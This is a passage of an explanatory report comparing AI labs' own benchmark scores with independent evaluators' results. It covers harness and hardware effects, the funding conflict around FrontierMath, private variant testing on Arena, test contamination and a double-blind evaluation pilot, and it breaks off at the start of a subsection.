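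OpenAI's comparison is weak because it looked for better settings after one of its own models had done badly, then compared its next model under those settings with an Anthropic model that hadn't had the same help. According to TNW, NVIDIA built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. Clearing a level isn't the same as doing so in few moves, and NVIDIA's harness may have helped in other ways. But if a different harness can improve Opus 5's results that much, the gap between 99.9% and 30.2% is weak evidence of which model is better.

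Testing each model with the memory features it will have in use is more useful to a company choosing a product. The standard harness is better for tracking models over time. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores, so readers can compare results from the same setup. It has also tested Astra in a third setup, where the model could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

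All of Astra's scores here came from the same outside evaluator, which had no reason to favour either harness. Even with an independent evaluator, a reader still has to find out what was measured.

### When both sides run the same exam

Labs' own scores agree most closely with outside ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran one model from each lab and compared the results with the lab's own scores.

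| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

The table omits an eighth model, Mistral Large, because Mistral had published no score of its own, and Epoch AI used one from another evaluator. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their results on this test.

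That conclusion is probably right about large exaggerations, but the test would miss small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors of two to three points are about what the choice of 198 questions alone would produce. Both sides used the same questions, so that source of error should mostly cancel out. Comparing answers question by question would detect smaller gaps. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if neither side had an advantage. The average gap is 1.1 points, too small to matter to most buyers.

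Llama 4 has the largest gap, at 2.8 points, but that is only five or six answers out of 198 questions. On this test, at least, Meta's own score was close to the outside one.

GPQA is easy to reproduce because the model only reads a question and picks a letter, with no tools and no machine to set up. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with an open OpenAI model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as scores varied across repeated runs with the same settings. Labs and outside evaluators can differ in many more ways when they run agentic tests.

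### Coding scores and the harness

CAIS runs SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives models only a command line. To check its setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

| Model | Lab's score | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
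| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | – |

OpenAI's scores were 7 to 16 points above those CAIS got with the Terminus-2 harness. When CAIS switched to Codex, the gaps shrank to between 0.3 and 3.7 points. On average, the harness accounts for about four fifths of the difference. The rest could come from chance, the machines used, or loopholes that CAIS closed before its runs and OpenAI may not have closed.

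The smaller OpenAI models lost the most without Codex. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 nano was almost exactly right for the model running in Codex, but much too high for the model running in a bare command line.

Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.5, by contrast, was within 0.2 points of CAIS's, and its score for Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points lower. A lab running its test to flatter its model would be unlikely to give it a lower score than an outsider using a plain harness.

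These gaps are large enough to change which model scores higher. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the labs' own figures, but Opus wins by 6.2 points with Terminus-2. A buyer could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if both labs accurately reported what their models did in their own setups.

SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak guide to coding skill. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. OpenAI then withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. Labs and outside evaluators face the same broken tasks, so the faults don't explain the gaps between their scores. But a close match only means that both ran the test in a similar way.

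More recent pairs of lab and outside scores are scarce. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra and 52% for Claude Fable 5.1, while OpenAI's launch table lists 57.9% and 55.8%. OpenAI scored its own model slightly lower than Artificial Analysis did and its rival higher, so Astra's lead was about two points in OpenAI's table instead of seven.

An exact match between two published scores can be weaker evidence than a near match, because both may come from the same measurement. Cognition and OpenAI both report 53.3% for Astra on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1. If each had run the test separately, with the 1.5 points of noise assumed earlier for a single score, their results would match to the decimal only about 2% of the time. It is more likely that one published the other's result.

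Some gaps come from differences in how much computation the model uses. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said the model had scored above 25% on FrontierMath with "aggressive" settings, while no rival had passed 2%. Later third-party results were lower. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound from a different version of o3. As with Llama 4, buyers of the released model couldn't expect to match the announced score.

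### Averages over many pairs

Single comparisons can mislead, since people tend to notice the surprising ones. For *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. He did the work as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and SPAR gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

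An average gap of five points is much larger than the gap on GPQA and close to the seven-point gap for the five models on SWE-Bench Pro. It is the best available estimate of a general tendency, but it depends on whether the scores were matched correctly. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks and, where records were incomplete, judged whether the lab and the outside evaluator had used the same method. If it paired a lab's high-effort score with an outsider's low-effort run, the difference would look like exaggeration by the lab. The project's audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models, for which effort settings matter most.

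SPAR's worked example doesn't fit its average gap either. The Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall mean, but the mean is 25 times as large. Many pairs of scores probably agree closely while a smaller number differ by a lot, as in the GPQA and coding tables above.

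Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the results differed by more than 5%. This figure counts differences in either direction, so it can't show whether labs score themselves too generously. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and two properly conducted runs of a short test might differ by that much.

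Their data also suggest that outside checks are most often missing where they would be most useful. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). On agentic benchmarks, the choice of harness alone can change a score by 15 points.

### When the outside score is too low

When a lab's score is five points higher than an outside one, part of the gap may come from the outside evaluator's mistakes rather than the lab's exaggeration. Most of these mistakes lower the score, because a lost connection, a shortened answer or a missing tool makes a model fail a task it could have done.

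Evaluators who test many companies' models often connect to all of them through one general-purpose interface, which can lower scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, which tests agents on customer-service conversations. Both companies have an interest in making their own interfaces look good, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show that an effect of this size is possible.

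In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested important models. According to Epoch AI, their scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed, so its earlier results had understated what they could do. Epoch AI now leaves the old results out of its default chart and publishes a dated list of changes, a kind of record that OpenAI's launch post lacked.

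Sometimes an outside evaluator doesn't get the model it asked for, as when Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts how often this happened, and on one test, ProgramBench, the rate was 100%. An outside score on that test is therefore very weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability. Anthropic can run the model without the safeguards, so its score and the outside one could differ widely even if both are correct.

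### Machines and time limits

The computer that runs the test can also change the result. If a coding agent's container has too little memory, a program may crash even though the code is correct. If the container has too little processing power, the agent may run out of time.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources, a gap too large to put down to chance. That is three times Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on version 4.0 in OpenAI's table. Two evaluators could test the same models with the same harness and effort setting and still disagree about which was ahead because one used larger machines.

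A time limit can also make scores depend on how fast the tester receives the model's output. CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce at most 300,000 tokens in that time, and one twice as fast can produce 600,000. A lab that tests its model on its own uncrowded servers may therefore finish tasks that an outsider can't finish on a busy launch day. CAIS published its limits, so readers can at least see that this risk exists.

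Time limits also matter on leaderboards where companies submit their own results. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (September 2025) reported that the developer of the agent OB-1 had to resubmit its scores with the correct time limits. The developer did so within days and OB-1 returned to first place, so the wrong limits had not decided the winner in that case.

The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting the limits. For version 4.0, the team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Fewer agents now run out of time or hit errors than in version 3.0, so Anthropic's research improved an outside test that is also used on its rivals' models.

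Repairing a benchmark's tasks can change scores more than the machines the tests run on. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too specific, some graders were too loose, and some tasks had broken because outside software had changed since the release. In the repaired version, 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958). Comparing a lab's score on 2.0 with an outside score on 2.1 could therefore suggest, wrongly, that the lab had greatly understated its model's performance.

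The ranking may have been less stable between versions 3.0 and 4.0. On version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 34.4% to 33.8%. On version 4.0, OpenAI's table has Fable 5 ahead, by 44.5% to 37.3%. Sol used fewer tokens on the older version, so looser time limits might have helped Fable 5 more. But the team also repaired some tasks and removed the easiest ones, and the two sets of scores may come from different harnesses, so the time limits are only one possible cause.

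## How can a lab influence a score it did not produce?

A lab does not control a test run by an outside evaluator, but it may still have paid for the questions, picked the model or bought the evaluator's other services. The clearest cases of such influence changing a published ranking come from Arena, where labs could try many unreleased models and publish only one, and where Meta entered a model tuned to please voters. Most of the other connections could let a lab bias a score, but there is little evidence that any lab has used them to do so.

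### Paying for the questions

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

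Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. It asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but not its access to the problems. The access became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained that the mathematicians writing the problems hadn't known about the link to OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

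The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only those who asked.

OpenAI could use its access to the problems to raise a model's score in two ways. It could train the model on them, though it had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to. It could also test each draft of the model on the problems and keep the changes that improved the score. No answers would enter the training data, but the finished model would suit this test unusually well, and rival labs couldn't tune their models this way.

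Epoch AI held back some FrontierMath material to check whether a lab had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the split between held-back and other material for the first version, in which Tier 4 is the hardest set.

| Set | Problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score, not held out | GPT-5.4 Pro's score, held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
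| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as it would if access helped. On Tier 4, it did much worse on such problems. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, five of which OpenAI had never seen. If access made no difference, about three of the eight would be expected to be unseen problems.

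These results are evidence against a large advantage, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out solutions.

The economist Paul Romer raised a different objection in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He wanted OpenAI's model tested on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and complained that OpenAI would own even the held-out questions. A lab that has a question can pay a mathematician to solve it. His objection still applies to Tiers 1–3, but applies less to Tier 4, where Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems.

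Access to the problems is less likely to have given a lab a large advantage on more recent scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, which left 41 unpublished ones in FrontierMath's Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% fits 40 correct answers out of 41, which would mean it missed at most one held-out problem. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% fits 36 out of 41, and Anthropic had no access to the problems. OpenAI doesn't have all 41 problems unless its access has widened, so Epoch AI probably ran the GPT-6 Astra test or helped to run it.

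Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset" of it, and links to a fuller conflict-of-interest statement. In June 2025, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that this exclusive access "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer labs equal access and name funders before release.

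Epoch AI owns the next benchmark in the series, a collection of unsolved problems released in July 2026. Anyone can buy the programs that check the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. It therefore had access that its rivals lacked, although this time they could have bought it too.

### Trying many models in private

Arena's ratings, which come from users' votes, work like those in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one rated 11 points higher should win about 52%.

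If a lab tests many codenamed variants on Arena and releases the one with the highest rating, luck tends to inflate that rating, just as it does when a lab reports the effort setting that scored best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice using records of two million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

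"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much luck could affect Arena ratings. Two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about ±21 points each, overlapped.

Arena was right about the noise, but a lab that can choose between the two ratings benefits from that noise. With margins of that size, the higher of two identical copies' ratings would be 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 21 points too high.

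The size of the effect on Arena's real rankings is harder to determine. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both be right. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

Those 11 points imply a standard error of about 5 points per rating, half that of the Aya copies. This difference is plausible if the Aya copies had fewer votes, so the two sides may disagree less about the effect of luck than it appears from their headline numbers.

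Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena counts old and new votes equally, an 11-point bias in the first 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after 27,000. The rating is therefore least reliable just after launch, when the lab and the press are most likely to quote it.

New votes won't remove a real difference between variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked strong in internal tests. Their ratings were 38 points apart, about twice the standard error of the difference, and nine models ranked between them. Arena considers it useful to help labs find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the most helpful at work, and repeated trials let a lab select for votes. The resulting score is an acceptable measure of what Arena's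 users like, but readers should discount it as a measure of general quality.

In its first public response, Arena said it publishes only the rating of the model a lab releases. Willison found this disappointing because Arena did not address the main complaint, that a lab could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the one it released. He also thought people could have learned from the unpublished scores how well each lab was doing.

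The two sides also disagree about whether every lab had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues wrote that only favoured labs knew they could test several variants. Arena pointed to rules it had published in March 2024 and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that labs could test several variants, so the earlier rules evidently hadn't made this clear.

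Several of the critics had an interest too, because they worked for Cohere, a lab with models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

As of October 2026, Arena's rules, titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, included one of the paper's five proposals in full.

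| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the lab, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three | Labs may test several, with no stated maximum |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | Arena may retire models for several reasons, with no quota |
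| Show users the models whose ratings are least certain more often | Arena usually shows public models equally often, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has gone further than it promised in one respect. In 2025 it planned to label a score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten variants at once. It now applies a "preliminary" label to the score of any model it tested anonymously before release. The rules don't include the number of new votes needed to remove the label.

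Even if labs tested nothing in private, luck would usually inflate the top score in a noisy ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. Correcting for it changed the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them, and on 12 the top tier contained more than one model. Private trials add another round of selection before the public ranking begins.

### Supplying a special version

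In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared near the top of Arena's ranking, but Arena had tested a different version from the one people could download. Arena said the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The entry's full name included the word "Experimental", so Meta had not completely hidden the difference.

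Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes and answers for inspection, added the downloadable version and tightened its rules. A lab that wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

A lab can also influence a model's behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's request. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the lab choose the system prompt when Arena tested a public model. The later version omits this provision. Arena may have ended the practice or just shortened the text.

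A lab could also serve a model better to an evaluator than to other customers. It might recognise the evaluator's account and give it faster machines, more computation or a stronger checkpoint. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user ofirpress wrote that labs give evaluators free credits, usually once their benchmark is popular. Another user asked whether the lab would then know which requests to treat "with care".

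Artificial Analysis checks for this by posing as an ordinary customer, a practice known as mystery shopping. When a company has supplied the account or key for a test, the firm also registers a separate anonymous account and compares the results, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. That document covers speed and reliability, but the firm's founders told the podcast Latent Space that they use the same check for intelligence tests.

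Mystery shopping, in which an evaluator tests a model through an anonymous account, works only once the model is on public sale. Before then, the lab has to give the evaluator access, so it knows who is running the test. The evaluator can repeat the test anonymously after launch, but by then the press has reported the first score. The lab could also recognise the benchmark's questions even if the account is anonymous.

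Outsiders can run a stronger check on models whose weights anyone can download. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began running its own copies of some of these models and comparing them with the versions that hosting companies sell. Each comparison uses 4,250 answers across tool use, science questions and recall from long documents. The check is mainly meant to catch hosts that serve a weaker copy, but it would also detect a host that served a better model than the official one. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights.

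An evaluator can also have innocent reasons for switching to a lab's preferred connection. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2026 Arena moved two versions of an image model, Cosmos3, from an outside host to the model's native service. If the outside host had been degrading the images, the new score is fairer. The dated public entry lets readers see the change but doesn't give the reason.

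### Owning part of the evaluator

Meta bought part of Scale AI in June 2025, and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. As a part-owner, Meta could press for easier treatment of its own models, learn about unpublished tasks or find out how rivals did in private tests.

None of this proves that Scale AI has favoured Meta. Outsiders could check for this by comparing Scale AI's results before and after June 2025 with those of an evaluator that Meta doesn't own, using the same tasks and harness. If Meta's models improved only in Scale AI's results, that would be evidence of bias. The other two risks, leaked tasks and leaked results, would be harder for them to detect.

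Individual investors create a weaker version of the same conflict. Nat Friedman, one of the two Artificial Analysis backers whom Meta hired, also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, according to Epoch AI. He had ties to two evaluators and to a lab that both score. But the pilot came before Meta hired him, and a small investor may have no say in how a firm runs its tests.

Venture capital firms often invest in both evaluators and labs. Andreessen Horowitz has put money into the evaluators Arena and Vals AI, and in 2023 it led a funding round for the French lab Mistral. It would gain if Mistral did well in their rankings, but it would lose if buyers stopped trusting the evaluators. Which interest is stronger depends on the size of its holdings, which a list of investors doesn't show.

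### Buying practice material

A lab can also buy training material that resembles a test. Some companies, such as Datacurve and Scale AI, produce both training data and benchmarks. Their staff could write both to the same standards, with the same kinds of projects and the same ideas about what counts as a good answer. A lab that bought the training data might then do better on the benchmark without seeing any of its tasks.

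Singh and colleagues tested how training on data from Arena affects a model's scores. They trained versions of one model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena's prompts, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when the share was 70%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in Arena's live rankings. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training data from the right source can raise a score on a related test much more than it improves the model generally.

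Labs don't get equal amounts of this material. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. Arena showed the leading models more often, which it said was meant to improve users' experience. A lab that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model gets, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, an earlier set of rules, also gave labs up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. Arena still shares conversations from private tests to help labs improve their models. This data sharing is the best-documented way a commercial relationship could raise a score, though nobody has measured how much it has raised any particular lab's.

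A benchmark publisher's other business can give it a reason to want high or low scores. Cognition gains if the labs' models look capable inside its coding agent, but not if the labs' own agents look capable. A company that sells data gains when models fail its test.

Non-profits have business ties as well. Epoch AI names Google as a partner and does paid work for large AI companies, using the profits to support its public data and independent reports. Besiroglu and three other employees left in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. Epoch AI has said it might negotiate a deal when departing staff want to make money from work they did there, so work on a benchmark could later become part of a product for labs.

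### Needing the next invitation

An evaluator that wants to publish on launch day needs the lab to give it early access to the model. If it publishes a harsh result, the lab could give that access to a competitor next time. Even if the lab never threatens this, the evaluator can foresee it and might soften a report or leave out an awkward test.

Any influence by a lab would be hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues warn that readers often can't tell whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the access an evaluator gets can shape its whole method. Even an independent evaluator can't study a model's training or internal workings if it can only send the model requests.

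In June 2025, Epoch AI was considering whether to test models before release. It expected to learn from working closely with labs but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned. Evaluators that refuse such terms remain free to publish but usually can't test a model until it is released.

An evaluator's bargaining power depends on its audience. Arena can require a lab to keep a model available for at least 30 days because labs want to appear in its ranking. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it continues until it can publish a score. But its *FAQ* says that a codenamed model joins the public ranking only if the lab releases it, so a lab can still hide a bad private result by not releasing the model.

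Evaluators' praise in launch posts, such as the quotations in OpenAI's post for Astra, is a milder sign of dependence. It can't have changed a score that already existed, but an evaluator who has publicly praised a model may be slower to report a fault in it later. Evaluators could avoid the problem by giving labs only the results and publishing their opinions on their own websites.

### The AEF-1 standard

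The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR, Transluce and RAND. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it discloses.

If an evaluator demands the right to publish, a lab can give its next evaluation to one that doesn't. Shared terms could help, because a lab would have fewer alternatives if most respected evaluators insisted on the same conditions.

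AEF-1 is voluntary, however, so the Forum can't make a lab grant access or force an evaluator outside the group to follow it. It also deals with evaluations that a lab and an outsider arrange together. Many influences on launch scores fall outside those arrangements, including who owns the evaluator, who sold the lab its training data and how many variants the lab tried first.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for safety audits that would cover more of these cases. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between a lab and an auditor would have to wait a set period first. Standard contract terms would make it harder for labs to shop around for a friendly auditor. Labs could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

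They also want governments to set up a non-profit body that could enforce the rules, which would otherwise be voluntary, by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Transluce and Epoch AI, so they know the problems first-hand but would also be subject to the rules they propose. Until such a body exists, the main penalty for an evaluator that hides a conflict of interest is damage to its reputation if someone finds out. FrontierMath's conflict came to light after about two months, when a contractor complained.

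## Can the test be hidden from the lab?

OpenAI could see most of the FrontierMath problems because it had paid for them, but a lab can also get test questions without trying. Copies of public tests end up in the text that labs collect to train their models. Evaluators with a private test still have to send the questions to the lab's servers to get the model's answers. In August 2026, Google and four outside organisations ran a trial designed to hide the questions from Google while its model answered them. It worked with a small model, but the evaluators still had to take some things on trust.

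### How questions reach the lab

HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI wrote, has been public since 2021. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave problem 66 to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The model solved it, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, which it could hardly have done without seeing the test in training. The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and the reference answer. By that rule, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval, or about 15 of its 164 problems. The rule misses a model that remembers how to solve a problem but not the exact wording, so these figures could understate contamination.

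The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test questions is to search its training data for them. But *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose that data, even when they let people download the model. Other methods look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence about the exact words of a question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research showing that these signs can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the result.

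*BenchChecker* (2026) analysed 159 sets of results from SWE-bench Verified and a similar Java benchmark. Closed models scored significantly lower once the researchers removed the problems the models had probably seen in training. This suggests contamination had raised their scores, though the researchers had to infer what was in the training data.

An unpublished test can't leak through the web, but the lab's servers receive each question in readable form whenever an evaluator queries a closed model. On a private FrontierCode task, the lab would receive the description, the parts of the project that the agent opened and every edit it made. The hidden tests could stay on the evaluator's machine, but the lab's engineers could still work out a solution and train the model on it. The questions may be more likely to reach the next model by accident, if the servers keep logs for debugging and another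 team later uses those logs as training data.

An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Labs guard the weights closely because anyone with a copy can run the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. They argue that most work on outside access has protected the lab's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

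### The usual remedies

Evaluators often hold back part of a test. ARC Prize had both a "semi-private" and a fully private set of puzzles for its ARC-AGI benchmark, and it tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this choice to the risk of exposing questions through the lab's API. Withholding the fully private set kept its puzzles secret but meant they couldn't be used to judge o3.

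MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, does something similar with AILuminate, which tests how models respond to dangerous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. MLCommons also keeps a reserve that no model has processed and can add new prompts as old ones become less useful. A reserve only delays the problem, since a prompt stops being secret the first time a tester sends it to a closed model in the ordinary way.

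Evaluators can also keep writing new tasks, so that the test is always newer than the model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls this dynamic benchmarking. It requires less trust in the lab, but it is laborious for agentic coding, where one task can take a maintainer 40 hours. It also makes scores hard to compare over time, as happened with FrontierCode 2.0.

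Using unsolved problems is an extreme version of this remedy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems had no known answers to leak at the start. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so the benchmark becomes less useful as mathematicians and models solve its problems. The same approach could work for coding tasks with a measurable target, such as making a program faster than anyone has managed, but it wouldn't help to judge whether a maintainer would accept a patch.

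The simplest safeguard is for the lab to promise not to store the questions, which evaluators call zero logging, or not to train on them. OpenAI's agreement with Epoch AI only bans training, which is weaker because the lab can still use the questions to choose between versions of a model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work for Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that zero logging and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". They may be right, but outsiders can't inspect a lab's logs, and the only visible sign of a broken promise might be an unusually good score.

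### Secrecy can hide mistakes

A private test also has fewer people checking it for errors. FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half when an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

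If correct solutions failed on all 147 faulty problems, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose after the revision, while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated how much of this mathematics they could do. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected version, far above that 58% maximum.

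Publishing the FrontierMath problems might not have exposed the errors any sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI still took about a year and a half to publish its audit. But anyone could have done that audit, whereas readers of FrontierMath scores had to rely on Epoch AI to find and admit its own errors, as it did. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by letting independent experts confidentially check a random sample and publish the error rate.

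### Inside the double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced its trial on 27 August 2026. It called the method double-blind because the lab doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was already a year old. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) describes it as a fast, cost-efficient model for tasks such as translation.

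In the first of two evaluations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, used prompts from MLCommons' unused AILuminate reserve, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. Another non-profit, OpenMined, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

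#### A sealed computer

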